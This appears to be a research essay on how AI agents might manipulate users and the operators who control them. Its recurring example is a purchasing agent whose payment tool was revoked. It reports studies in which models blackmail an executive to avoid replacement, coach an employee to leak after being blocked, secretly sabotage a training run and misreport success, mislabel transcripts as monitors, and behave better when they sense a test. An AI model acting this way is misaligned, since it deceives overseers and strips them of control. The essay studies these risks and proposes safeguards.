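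Most participants didn't notice the steering, and a "Sponsored" label didn't significantly reduce it. When the researchers told the model to hide the steering, fewer than 10% of participants detected it. Readers came to little harm, since the sponsored books were chosen at random and may have been as good as the rest. But the result suggests that an agent can steer people's choices through its recommendations, without making an argument they would think to resist. If a purchasing agent always recommended the same supplier for new orders, it would be hard to tell whether it had good reasons.

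### Manipulation as distinct from persuasion

Good advice also changes what people do, so an effect on behaviour alone isn't evidence of manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by misrepresenting facts or exploiting biases. Rational persuasion gives people evidence and lets them weigh it. The researchers measured separately how often a model used manipulative techniques and how often people did what it steered them towards.

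Researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, with tasks on public policy, finance and health. A third of participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. Another third talked to a model that had the same kind of goal but was told not to deceive. The rest read cards that also argued for one side, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds to one-sided written arguments.

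The finance task is the most similar to the purchasing agent's work. Participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then bet a real bonus of about £1 on the strategy they had chosen. These percentages come from the study's counts.

| Finance task | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the favoured fund, among people who began with the other | 65% | 62% | 35% |
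| Staked some of their bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |

The conversation had a large effect on an imaginary portfolio and a much smaller one on real money. Even the smaller effect is hard to interpret, because participants were betting on their own final strategy, and the conversation may have made them more confident without making them follow the model.

The effects were weaker in the health task. Neither version of the model had a significant effect on spending, and the version not told to manipulate strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. Results in India also differed broadly from those in the other two countries. A company therefore can't assume that a test on one subject, or in one country, will predict how its own staff respond.

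In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative techniques when it was told to use them, and 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet the instructions usually didn't make it better at changing what people believed or did. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less success, but the model may have used them when people were already resisting.

A filter that looks for manipulative language might catch the agent falsely claiming that it needs its payment tool back by Thursday, since false urgency is one of the techniques on Akbulut and colleagues' list. But it would miss persuasion that works without such techniques. Detection was also unreliable. The language model that did the labelling was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult ones.

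### What people do after ordinary conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary conversations rather than people who knew they were in an experiment. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, took 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They used language models to search for signs of possible disempowerment, their term for Claude distorting a user's beliefs, making moral judgements on the user's behalf or taking over decisions that should reflect the user's own values.

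In 0.076% of conversations, there was potential for severe distortion of the user's beliefs. In 0.048%, or about one in 2,000, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. Some ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or lost money. In another 0.018%, or about one in 5,600, users acted on Claude's words and regretted it, typically after sending a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted.

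These acts did people far more harm than losing a £1 bonus would, but the rates don't show how often people follow a model's advice in general, because they exclude anyone who sent a draft and was happy with it. The rates probably also understate the harm, because the researchers could see regret only if the user returned to the same conversation to express it. Most people who acted on a false belief still believed it afterward.

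The study also had no comparison group, and many of these users already held the belief and asked Claude to confirm it. The usual problem was that Claude agreed too readily, which it could do without any plan to manipulate anyone. If the head of finance already suspects a duplicate database entry, the purchasing agent could mislead her just by agreeing.

The risk varied with the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those on software development. An office that uses an agent to match invoices is probably nearer the lower figure. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that users rated those with this potential more favorably than usual. A company shouldn't treat staff satisfaction as evidence that the agent's influence is harmless.

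### From a £1 bonus to a €48,000 payment

The amount of evidence falls sharply as the stakes rise.

| Outcome | Main evidence | What the reader had at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Changed opinion | Trials with about 81,000 people by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025 and Hackenburg and colleagues in 2026, and others on conspiracy beliefs | Nothing |
| Small immediate act | Trials of petitions, donations, book choices and small investments, with about 30,000 people | A signature, a book or a few pounds |
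| Costly act against interest or duty | No trial among these; signs of harm in ordinary conversations, without a comparison group | Relationships, savings, legal trouble |

The gap in the last row will be hard to fill because researchers can't ethically persuade people to ruin themselves. They could test whether trained staff break a payment rule in a realistic exercise, but none of these trials did. Until someone runs that test, any claim about how likely the clerk is to pay is mostly guesswork.

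Sceptics also point out that trial participants were paid to sit through the conversation. This seriously weakens predictions about elections, since few voters would choose to spend a quarter of an hour arguing with a chatbot. It matters less in an office, where the clerk's job includes reading what the agent writes. The trials may even understate the risk there, because participants were talking to an unfamiliar chatbot and the clerk has learned to trust the agent. But they may also overstate it, because the clerk has to answer for a bad payment and the participants had nothing at stake.

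Persuasion also fades. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants in September 2026, typically ten months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they could no longer detect any effect on donations. Fading would limit an agent trying to slowly change the company's view of a supplier, unless it kept repeating the message. But fading offers little protection against a single bad payment, because the clerk needs to stay convinced for only a few minutes.

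In most of these trials, participants also heard only one side. The clerk can check a claim with colleagues, records and suppliers, and the success of corrections in the conspiracy experiments suggests that such sources can undo a false belief. They help only if the clerk consults them before paying. A company can ensure this by requiring a call to a number already on file before anyone changes a supplier's bank details.

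### Manipulation in safety frameworks

Developers and regulators disagree about where manipulation belongs among AI risks. An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing and controlling dangerous capabilities, listed persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The April version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced these with three tracked categories that exclude persuasion. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

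The last two measures target people who misuse OpenAI's products. If a model misled a clerk on its own initiative, only the Model Spec would clearly apply, and it describes how a model should behave but does not prevent it from behaving otherwise.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. Experts were divided over the new framework as a whole. In the same Fortune article, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update but objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had further training. His objection also applies to persuasion, given how much later training changed GPT-4o's persuasive effect. A forum post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected most strongly to the removal of persuasion from the framework.

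The framework was still in use in August 2026, when OpenAI applied it to the cyber capabilities of its Astra model. That doesn't show whether OpenAI has since put persuasion back on the list.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, included tests for harmful manipulation in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, and Akbulut and colleagues expanded on those tests. They write that the EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only if these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its results.

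They argue that developers should also test for manipulative behaviour itself, because they can measure it before release and because the attempt wrongs a person even if it fails. This is sensible, though their own results show that such tests won't reveal which models are most likely to succeed. Under a definition based on harm, however, the finance office would learn that the agent had manipulated the clerk only after the money had gone.

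## Whether a system can manipulate the people who run it

Most people in the persuasion trials had no power over the model that talked to them. The head of finance, by contrast, can restore the purchasing agent's payment tool, raise its limits or shut it down. But she may be harder to persuade, because she already knows something has gone wrong.

### How operators differ from the public

Operators read much of what a model writes because supervising it is part of their job. After an incident, they may also ask the model to explain what it did, and its explanation can influence how they judge it. The purchasing agent, for example, may have more information about the odd payments than anyone in the office.

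But operators have defences that the public lacks. Their company can train them to expect manipulation. They can check logs and, unlike the gatekeeper in the AI-box experiment, ask colleagues or stop reading whenever they like.

*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* describes five scenarios in which an AI system persuades someone at an AI developer to weaken control over AI. In one, a chief executive relaxes safety standards, and in another, a security analyst suppresses important alerts. Eight researchers rated the scenarios, and the median rating for four of the five was "realistic" or "very realistic". They disagreed about which was most dangerous, and nearly every scenario received every rank from first to last. Those with low estimates tended to stress practical barriers, such as monitors that look for manipulation, while those with high estimates tended to assume that the AI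 had overcome those barriers.

An attempt at manipulation can also backfire. If the purchasing agent gives the head of finance a bad argument for restoring its tools, she may trust it less than if it had stayed quiet.

### The engineer who acted for LaMDA

In 2022, Google asked engineer Blake Lemoine to investigate whether its conversational model LaMDA used discriminatory language. According to *Artificial Influence* (2023), while talking to LaMDA he first suspected and then became convinced that it was sentient, meaning able to have feelings and experiences. In one transcript, LaMDA wrote that it was a person and feared being turned off.

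Lemoine argued LaMDA's case inside Google and then in public. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* reports that he also spoke to a member of the US House Judiciary Committee about what he considered Google's unethical treatment of the model, and that he hired a lawyer to defend LaMDA's right to exist. But Lemoine said that LaMDA asked him to find an attorney and he only made the introduction (Lodewick, 2022, *Google’s suspended AI engineer corrects the record*).

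Kahn (2022) reported in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’* that Google had investigated his claims and found them baseless. The company put him on paid leave for leaking confidential information and other actions, including trying to hire a lawyer, and later dismissed him.

Lemoine, an engineer assigned to examine the model, took these risks after text conversations with it. His expertise may not have protected him because he didn't rely on it. He wrote that he had judged LaMDA to be a person "in his capacity as a priest, not a scientist", according to Bloomberg's *Google suspends engineer who claimed AI bot had become sentient* (2022).

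None of the persuasion trials tested whether people would take such a large personal risk, so the case is useful evidence that text can lead someone to do so. But it is a single case that became famous because it was so unusual, and it doesn't show how often other operators would do the same. Others at Google reviewed Lemoine's evidence and rejected it, and he couldn't decide the company's policy on LaMDA alone.

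### The return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5. Paying customers protested, and OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) noted that some users had become attached to the model, which had a reputation for trying to please people.

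OpenAI (2026) later gave more ordinary reasons for the reversal, saying that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work, particularly creative work, to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. OpenAI then gave its newer models more personality and settings for tone. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, but developers could still use the model through the API. By then, OpenAI reported, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day. That figure may understate its popularity, because only paying users had regained access.

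Neither case shows that a model intended the result. LaMDA's training material probably included many stories about machines that fear being switched off, so it could have written about that fear without planning to recruit Lemoine. *Artificial Influence* describes LaMDA as persuading him "inadvertently". The accounts of GPT-4o's return contain no evidence that the model asked anyone to protest. Its users liked it, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to listen to them.

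Pressure to restore a system can therefore come from its users alone. Finance staff, for example, might want a payment tool back because they are tired of entering payments by hand. OpenAI's second attempt suggests that having a replacement ready can help. If another program can match invoices to orders, the head of finance will find it easier to keep the payment tool switched off.

### Threats in simulations

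In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models would deliberately put pressure on people. In the simulations, described in *Agentic misalignment*, each of 16 models managed email at a fictional company. From the emails, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. It could send messages without anyone's approval. Nobody told the models to threaten the executive, but many did.

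Anthropic ran one version in which the model also had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans, such as serving American interests at a firm that was becoming more global. In another version, the model had no assigned goal and its replacement would have the same priorities. The table gives the share of 100 runs in which selected models used blackmail.

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goal | Replacement only |
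|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% |

No model blackmailed anyone when it faced neither replacement nor a goal conflict. The goal seems to have mattered most for GPT-4.1, while the threat of replacement was usually enough to make Claude Opus 4 blackmail someone. Anthropic also counts a plan to restrict a model's autonomy among the threats that can trigger such behaviour, and revoking a model's tools restricts its autonomy.

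The percentages don't show how often real agents would threaten their operators. Anthropic's researchers repeatedly rewrote the scenarios to make two Claude models misbehave more. They removed the honest alternatives, for example by making other managers unreachable, and placed the affair and the shutdown close together in a short set of emails. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such threats in real use.

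It is also hard to tell whether the models took the scenario seriously. In a further test, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being evaluated. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. This suggests that good behaviour in an obvious test may be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere, though a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what causes its behaviour.

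Every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely on this evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. But in a longer account of the same work, also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Anthropic relied more on teaching those later models the reasons for good behaviour, partly by training them to advise people facing ethical dilemmas.

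Sonnet 4.5's 0% blackmail rate may also depend on the model recognising that it is being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate rose to about 7% when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of that recognition. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks can't yet rule out a Claude model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

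Lynch and colleagues also describe a real incident in which a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected code from an agent known as MJ Rathbun. The agent then published an article attacking him personally, apparently to pressure him into changing his mind. He didn't operate the agent, but he could decide whether to accept its code.

### What changes when only the chat remains

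The agent needed a tool to publish that article, and the models in Anthropic's simulations needed email. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) divides manipulation into incentives, persuasion and deception. Revoking an agent's tools affects its use of each differently.

Threats are a kind of incentive, and they depend most on tools. Without email, an agent can't write to the executive's wife, and it can't threaten the executive unless he opens the chat. It could still reveal his affair to the next employee who opens it. The operators can prevent this by starting a fresh conversation that contains only the records the agent needs. Anthropic similarly recommends comparing what a model can read with what the people who talk to it need to know.

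A model that can only write text can still persuade or deceive the people who read it. Lynch and colleagues describe a simulation in which a model lost its direct ways to reach people outside the company and turned to a person who still had them. Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, an assistant in a fictional team at Anthropic. Atlas found evidence that the company was overstating a safety result and told management, who replied that they had reviewed the concern and were confident in the result. Atlas then tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. Atlas could also read a channel shared with other companies but couldn't post there.

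Atlas turned to Jenny, a junior researcher who could post. It gave her the evidence, listed the ways a human could make it public, and kept her informed as outsiders praised the misleading result. Jenny was afraid of losing her job. Atlas said it wouldn't ask her to sacrifice her career, but promised her every document it had if she decided to act. It then drafted a question that would look like ordinary curiosity about methods, and she posted it.

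Another AI model played Jenny, so the simulation doesn't show that a real employee would have given in. Atlas also had a legitimate concern and warned Jenny about the risks. Lynch and colleagues found that models leaked information themselves in only 9 of 260 runs across 13 models, but they had no reliable way to count this kind of coaching.

Atlas could message Jenny on the company's internal chat, while the purchasing agent has to wait until somebody writes to it. But the head of finance will probably do that when she wants to know what went wrong.

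### A trial in which a model asked for access

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested a more relevant situation with 120 people recruited online. Each person made four decisions with an AI adviser. In two, chosen at random, the adviser had a hidden goal.

In three of the decisions, the goal was to persuade the participant to hire the weaker of two candidates, choose a bold business strategy that the data didn't support, or invest in a fund that mainly benefited the broker. In the fourth, a coding agent helping to set up a website tried to persuade the user to extend its permissions so that it could read and change files throughout their home directory, the folder that holds a person's own files.

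Without any protection, participants did what the hidden goal required 65.4% of the time. Wachowiak and colleagues had no group that decided without an adviser, so this figure includes people who would have made the same choice anyway. Someone picking among the three funds at random would choose the broker's favourite a third of the time.

For half the participants, a second model read the conversation and sent them private warnings. These warnings lowered the agent's success rate at getting file access by 39 percentage points, so at least 39% of participants without warnings must have granted it. The figure is probably higher, since the rates without warnings were similar across the four decisions. Each estimate is based on only about 30 conversations.

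Unlike the head of finance, the participants had seen nothing to make them suspicious. They were giving a new agent its first permissions, and the files they risked were part of an exercise. She would be returning a tool to an agent that had already made fraudulent-looking payments, and she would be held responsible if she was wrong. But she also has months of experience of the agent being right.

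Suspicion also offers limited protection. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* cites two 2026 studies in which people seemed quite bad at detecting sabotaged research, even with a language model's help. According to the paper, the wider threat of AI persuading the people who control it has not yet been systematically studied.

### Separating the decision from the conversation

*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* also breaks the risk into steps, which helps show what each safeguard does. For the agent to regain the payment tool through manipulation, the head of finance must discuss the tool with the agent, the agent must try to mislead her, she must believe the agent, and her decision must take effect. The chance that all four happen is the product of each step's chance, given the steps before it. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

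| Step | Chance without safeguards | Safeguard | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| She discusses the tool with the agent | 50% | Someone else uses the chat, and she decides from records | 5% |
| The agent tries to mislead her | 10% | None, since revocation doesn't change the model | 10% |
| She believes it | 40% | A second model warns her | 20% |
| Her decision takes effect | 100% | A second person must also approve | 50% |
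| All four | 2% | | 0.05% |

In this example, three fairly weak safeguards together reduce the risk by a factor of 40. But the calculation leaves out the risk that the clerk will use the chat and then ask the head of finance to restore the tool. The head of finance could then hear the agent's argument without opening the chat, and she may give it more weight because it comes from a colleague. Atlas's question reached the outside researchers in much the same way, under Jenny's name.

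The company could require every request for the tool to state whether the agent suggested it or worded any part of it. A clerk may leave this out, perhaps without realising how much of the idea came from the agent. So the request should also list the facts that support it and give a source other than the agent for each fact.

The second approver also has to judge independently. The clerk and the head of finance both save time if the payment tool comes back, so someone from outside the department would be a better choice. That person could record a decision before hearing what the head of finance thinks. A small firm might have to ask its outside accountant.

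The company also needs to define what counts as approval. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) reports an incident in a research system. After the lead investigator shared an ordinary technology article for discussion, an agent installed 107 unauthorised software components and overrode an earlier refusal by a second agent that was supposed to oversee it. The paper concludes that ambiguous remarks in conversation aren't enough to authorise serious actions, and that software should enforce a refusal until someone formally changes it.

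The payment tool should stay off even if the head of finance types "that sounds reasonable" in the chat. Turning it back on should require a change to the harness's settings that neither she nor the clerk can make alone.

### Records the agent can't change

The purchasing agent's explanation for the odd payments is a duplicate database entry. The operators can check parts of this explanation without questioning the agent further. The database's change history should show when the second entry appeared, who or what created it, and when someone corrected it. The bank's records show which accounts received the money, and if those accounts don't match the duplicate entry, the explanation is wrong.

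The source of each record matters because the agent could change the database. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with a planned training run, and the project lead restricted its posting in a discussion channel. The model secretly altered the run so that the planned change had no effect, then reported success, which the run's ordinary logs also indicated. It did this or something similar in 11 of 20 runs of the simulation. Of the other 11 models, only one intervened secretly, in a single run.

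In the case described in most detail, the project lead got the truth by asking precise questions, such as whether the summary had left out any local changes. The head of finance could likewise ask the agent whether it created or edited the supplier's entry, rather than asking generally what went wrong. But in another run, the model invented the measurements its team expected, and the project lead discovered this only by comparing the files directly. For the payments, the head of finance could compare the agent's account with the bank's statement or a database backup that the agent never had permission to change.

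Even a true explanation may not justify restoring the tool. Suppose the records confirm that there was a duplicate entry and that someone has removed it. The agent may still have noticed the problem and paid anyway, or may make a similar mistake with the next duplicate. The claim that the month-end run will fail unless the tool is restored by Thursday needs a separate check, and the person who did the run before the company had an agent can probably say whether it is true.

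### A second model that gives warnings

In the trial by Wachowiak and colleagues, the warning model cut the overall success rate of hidden goals from 65.4% to 30.4%. It could only advise the user, not block messages, and it was older and weaker than the model it watched. In simulations with AI models in place of users, even a warning model no more capable than the simulated user cut the success rate from 34.7% to 13.5%. But AI models were poor stand-ins for people, so the human trial is better evidence.

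Warnings also put people off good advice. When the adviser had no hidden goal, warnings reduced the share of appropriate decisions by 8.6 percentage points. If the same effects held in an office where one conversation in 100 was manipulative, warnings would prevent 3 or 4 bad decisions and about 85 good ones over 1,000 conversations.

That would be a bad trade for routine questions about invoices, but could be worth it for a request to restore the payment tool, where wrongly saying no only causes a delay. In the file-access task, people who received needless warnings usually offered something narrower instead of refusing outright. For example, they uploaded the specific file the agent needed, which is often what a security team would recommend.

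The second model may also have preferences that bias its judgments. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. When the prompt stated that an accurate label would help train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When the prompt reversed the consequence, the rate was 16.7%. Models from other developers made far fewer errors, but the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models were especially likely to approve of. A company might monitor the purchasing agent with a model from a different developer, which is less likely to share the agent's biases.

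### Returning the tool in stages

The company may eventually have good reason to restore the payment tool. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements when an agent's measured performance justifies it. The approvers can then consider that performance as well as the agent's own arguments.

The staff could start by giving the agent old invoices and a simulated payment tool, then compare its choices with the correct ones. An honest mistake, such as mishandling duplicate entries, should show up if the old invoices include similar cases. But a misaligned model that recognised the test might behave well until staff restored the real tool, and the results for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 make this a reasonable worry.

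The first real payments should therefore be small and go only to suppliers whose account numbers someone has confirmed by phone. The harness could cap the total at €500 a day and refuse payments to any other account. If the agent has deceived both approvers, it can then send at most €500 a day, and only to suppliers the company already knows.
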